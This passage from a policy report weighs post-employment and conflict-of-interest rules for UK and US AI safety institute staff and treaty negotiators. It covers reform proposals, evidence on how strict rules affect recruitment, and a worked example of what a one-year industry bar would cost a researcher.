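Delegations that negotiate binding limits are a harder case. If states were discussing a cap on the computing power companies may use for training, the most advanced developers could lose a lot of money, and the tobacco treaty's assumption of opposed interests would be much more accurate. States would have good reason to keep the companies' current employees off their delegations and to ask each other about former employees. They would still need people who could tell them whether a company could evade the cap, and many of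 those people would have worked for a developer.

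## Which further rules have been proposed, and would they cost governments expertise?

Several British reviews have called for tougher rules on jobs after government, and a bill in the US Congress would impose a five-year lobbying ban on former senior officials. These proposals cover officials in general, not AI institute staff or negotiators specifically. How much expertise governments would lose depends largely on whether the rules ban only lobbying or all work in the industry. A one-year ban on returning to an AI developer could cost a well-paid researcher hundreds of thousands of pounds.

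### The Ethics and Integrity Commission's review

In March 2026, during a scandal over Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to the US, Keir Starmer asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission to review the rules on lobbying, jobs after government and financial interests. The commission made 37 recommendations in July, according to Durrant in *Andy Burnham can make his immediate mark on ethics in public life*. Most concern lobbying, as the commission's chief executive explained in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On*.

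Allott reports that the commission wants the Cabinet Office to modernise the Business Appointment Rules on jobs after government and to "explore the potential for sanctions", which could include penalties for companies that hire people who break the rules. The commission also recommends a central public register of people and employers in serious breach, and better coordination, because eight bodies now share the work ACOBA used to do, according to Mortimer (2026) in *The UK Allows Former Politicians To Break Lobbying Rules With Impunity*. One of the eight is GCHQ, so an intelligence officer and a UK AISI tester who both want to join OpenAI may have to apply to different bodies.

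Penalties for employers could be more effective than penalties for individuals, because a developer that sells to the government would not want to appear on a public register. The institute would be badly placed to impose such penalties itself, since it relies on developers to share their models voluntarily.

The commission did not propose a specific penalty. Legal experts had told it that the rules would be unenforceable without criminal sanctions, and it feared that a harsher system would deter talented people from joining the public sector.

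The commission's lobbying proposals would reveal more about AI developers. The current register covers only consultant lobbyists, who do an estimated 4% to 6% of all lobbying. The commission wants to add companies' own policy staff, who would have to register contacts with senior officials and with outside advisers of similar standing, even unpaid ones. In 2025, this rule might have covered developers' messages to Matt Clifford when he was the prime minister's AI adviser. It would not cover advice that a former official gives inside a company, which is how Rishi Sunak describes his work for Anthropic.

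The commission also suggests raising the maximum fine for breaking the lobbying rules from £7,500 to £75,000. The new maximum would still be about half of what the UK AISI can pay a senior engineer in a year, and negligible for a large developer.

Andy Burnham became prime minister soon after the review came out, so the decision fell to him. In October the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* urged him to speed up reform. Later that month its chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that the government wanted to improve standards but that "momentum has slowed". Registering all lobbyists would need a new law, and Durrant notes that it is hard to find time for one in Parliament.

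Separately, in September the Civil Service Commission (2026) published its first audit of how departments apply the Business Appointment Rules to lower grades. In November it published a review, requested by ministers, of the rules for senior civil servants, special advisers and diplomats. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* presents reforming the rules as part of opening up the civil service to outsiders.

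### Other proposals

Earlier British proposals dealt more directly with enforcement. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, the Ethics and Integrity Commission's predecessor, recommended in *Upholding Standards in Public Life* that the government widen the Business Appointment Rules and enforce them through legal arrangements. The Institute for Government has argued for "restrictive covenants", clauses in civil servants' contracts that set out what they can't do after they leave. In 2023 the government promised to make the rules legally binding on ministers through a "ministerial deed", but Spotlight on Corruption's *Britain's revolving door rules are broken* (2024) found no sign of it nine months later. Eric Pickles, then chair of ACOBA, said the system "is bust and needs fixing" (Markson, 2024, *Pickles urges three immediate reforms to post-government jobs regulation*).

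A different proposal concerns people who join the government. The lawyer Nigel Boardman reviewed the UK government's dealings with Greensill Capital, a finance company that collapsed in 2021. His report, *Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance*, recommended that for a set period new civil servants should not deal with or promote their former employers. The US already has a one-year rule of this kind, but the UK does not.

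In *The lobbying review* (2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption calls for legally enforceable sanctions. It also wants the government to publish details of secondments in both directions, senior civil servants' conflicts of interest, and how departments manage those conflicts. Dianne Hayter, a Labour peer, suggested to Mortimer that former ministers who break the rules could lose their pensions.

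Alemanno (2026) argues in *The EU's Blind Spot on Staff Ethics* that a decade of EU ethics reform has concentrated on elected and appointed officials and largely overlooked career staff. If he is right, the reforms have focused less on the people who enforce the AI Act's rules on developers than on the commissioners above them.

Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8544* (2026) describes the American bill, which would ban former senior executive branch officials from lobbying for five years and permanently ban them from lobbying for foreign governments or entities those governments control. Its two sponsors introduced it in April 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. Most technical specialists at the American institute would probably be too junior to be covered.

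Some proposals concern AI directly. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from the US House of Representatives, has a part on the American institute and a separate section on "certifications and audits of temporary fellows". That section comes under research security, so it may be more about protecting secrets than managing company ties. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep former officials who joined AI companies out of senior AI posts. Kevin Wei and colleagues, who interviewed experts about industry influence on AI policy, recommended stronger ethics and transparency requirements, along with more technical expertise in government.

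### What different rules would have changed

**A public register of former employers and shareholdings** would show how many UK AISI staff came from AI developers. It would probably have made little difference to the Seoul commitments, because Geoffrey Irving's years at Google DeepMind were already public. It would be more useful in the US–China dialogue, where even the technical advisers' names are unknown. But a detailed register of junior staff could help foreign spies find people who work with unreleased models. The government could name only senior officials and delegates, and publish totals for junior staff.

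**Compulsory divestment** would have changed little for Ian Hogarth, who sold his stake in Anthropic under his agreement with the government. Clifford would have had to sell the AI investments that his agreement let him keep. The rule would be hardest on American company staff who take leave to work in government, because they would have to give up their unvested shares. Some would presumably stay at their companies instead.

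**Recusal from tests of a former employer's models** for one year would have kept Irving from testing DeepMind's models during his first eight months at the institute, since he left DeepMind in December 2023. The institute would have lost his help with those models while his knowledge was freshest. He could still have worked on the Seoul commitments, since they applied to 16 companies. Recusal would not have removed the assumptions he brought from DeepMind.

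**A longer cooling-off period** can mean a longer lobbying ban or a longer wait before taking a job. A five-year lobbying ban would have bound Sunak until July 2029 instead of July 2026, but he could still have taken the same internal advisory job. Elizabeth Kelly's work on beneficial deployments at Anthropic doesn't obviously involve lobbying either. A rule against joining any company whose testing agreement she had overseen would, at least for a time, have kept her from joining Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the employers most likely to want her experience.

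**A ban on lobbying foreign governments** would fill a gap in H.R. 8544, which wouldn't stop a former American negotiator from lobbying Japan for her new company. Choosing its length would be difficult. Clifford's job dealing with governments for Anthropic became public almost three years after he helped to negotiate the Bletchley agreements. A two-year ban would have expired by then, while a five-year ban on all such lobbying would have made the job almost impossible. A ban limited to agreements he had worked on would have let him do most of it.

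**Higher public pay** might attract people who can't afford to work for current salaries. It probably wouldn't have kept Jade Leung or Irving, who gave personal and family reasons for leaving. Raising 100 technical salaries from £145,000 to £300,000 would cost £15.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of the UK AISI's budget, and the new salaries would still be well below what some developers pay.

### Do strict rules put people off?

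Ministers share the Ethics and Integrity Commission's concern about recruitment. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for the Cabinet Office, wanted most former officials to be able to take outside jobs quickly so that the system could concentrate on the few difficult cases, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. A July 2025 ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025) said that people considering a civil service career should know which restrictions they might face when they leave. An engineer can plan for a known six-month wait more easily than for a decision officials make only after she has found a job.

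Spotlight on Corruption replies that the government arguably shouldn't employ people who are put off by fair and clear rules. This argument is more convincing for someone who hopes to profit from government contacts than for an engineer who wants to return to her profession. An institute that tests AI models may need the engineer even if her next job is at a developer.

Some evidence suggests that such rules affect who enters public office. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Raymond Fisman, Jetson Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2023) studies American states that introduced limits, at different times, on lobbying by former legislators. After a state adopted such a law, fewer new candidates ran and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. The drop in new candidates was largest among independents and moderates. These findings may not apply to engineers, who don't have to win elections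 and are less likely than legislators to become lobbyists.

Utility regulators are a closer comparison because they supervise a technical industry. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Marc Law and Cheryl Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms. Critics of strict rules would predict this, though states with such laws may differ in other ways that affect whom they appoint.

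If the UK applied a tough ban only above a certain grade, some specialists might turn down promotion to avoid it, much as some American officials appear to have kept their pay below the threshold for restrictions.

None of this evidence quantifies the effect on AI institutes. A ban on returning to industry would be most expensive there for staff who took the largest pay cuts to join.

### A researcher weighs a two-year post

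Suppose a researcher can earn £600,000 a year at an AI developer, including shares, or take a two-year post at the UK AISI for £145,000 a year. The company figure is an assumption. She wants to return to a developer afterwards, where her pay would be the same as before. The calculation covers three years and ignores tax, pay rises and changes in share prices.

She earns £1.8 million if she stays at the company and £890,000 if she joins the institute and then returns to industry immediately, so public service costs her £910,000.

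If the government bars her from working for AI companies for a year after she leaves, and she spends that year at a university earning £100,000, her three-year total falls to £390,000. She loses another £500,000, which raises the cost of taking the post by more than half.

| Assumed company pay per year | Pay lost with no bar | Extra loss from a one-year bar | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £110,000 | £100,000 | £210,000 |
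| £600,000 | £910,000 | £500,000 | £1,410,000 |
| £1,500,000 | £2,710,000 | £1,400,000 | £4,110,000 |

Her loss depends mostly on the company salary. Every extra £100,000 of annual company pay increases it by £300,000, while raising her university pay from £100,000 to £145,000 reduces it by only £45,000. If developers would pay her much more than the institute can, even a short bar costs her a lot.

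The cost to her also depends on how the rule defines "industry". If the bar covered only frontier AI developers and she could earn £450,000 at another technology company, it would cost her £150,000 instead of £500,000. A researcher who planned to return to a university would lose nothing. A broad bar would therefore tend to attract academics and people who want a long career in government, and put off people who see government as a break from industry. Some critics of the revolving door would welcome that change, but the institute would lose some of the people with the most recent experience of training large models.

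Short contracts make the problem worse. The £500,000 loss amounts to £250,000 a year over a two-year post, compared with £100,000 a year over five years. To compensate her fully through her salary over two years, the institute would have to pay her £395,000 a year, nearly three times its current maximum.

### Cheaper ways to protect integrity

The government could pay people during a waiting period. If 15 specialists a year left for developers, paying each £145,000 for a year would cost about £2.2 million, or 3% of the UK AISI's budget. That is affordable, but the researcher in the example would still lose £455,000 compared with going straight back to the company. A three-month wait would cut her loss to about £114,000. By then, tests of one unreleased model might be outdated, but she would still know how the institute tests models.

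A narrow ban can target only the work that causes the conflict. For example, a former tester could join OpenAI but stay away from government evaluations for a year. A former negotiator could advise the company on everything except the agreement she helped draft. Neither would have to give up much pay, so such bans should harm recruitment far less than requiring a year outside the industry.

People outside the company cannot easily check whether she has kept to the terms. A colleague could ask her over lunch which attacks the institute's testers use. Penalties for employers would give developers a reason to prevent this, but an investigator would still need a witness or a record of the conversation. Bans on lobbying foreign governments have a similar problem, because a British regulator may never hear about a meeting in Tokyo.

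Restrictive covenants could let the government limit later jobs by contract, without a new criminal offence. Courts in England generally uphold such clauses only if they go no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, so a narrow restriction has a better chance of being upheld than a general ban on working in AI. The restriction could be harder to enforce against someone who moves to San Francisco, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

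Of the proposed rules, disclosure would probably deter the fewest applicants. It lets ministers and other delegations discount advice from someone who owns shares in a developer, if they read the declaration and understand the technical question well enough to judge the advice.
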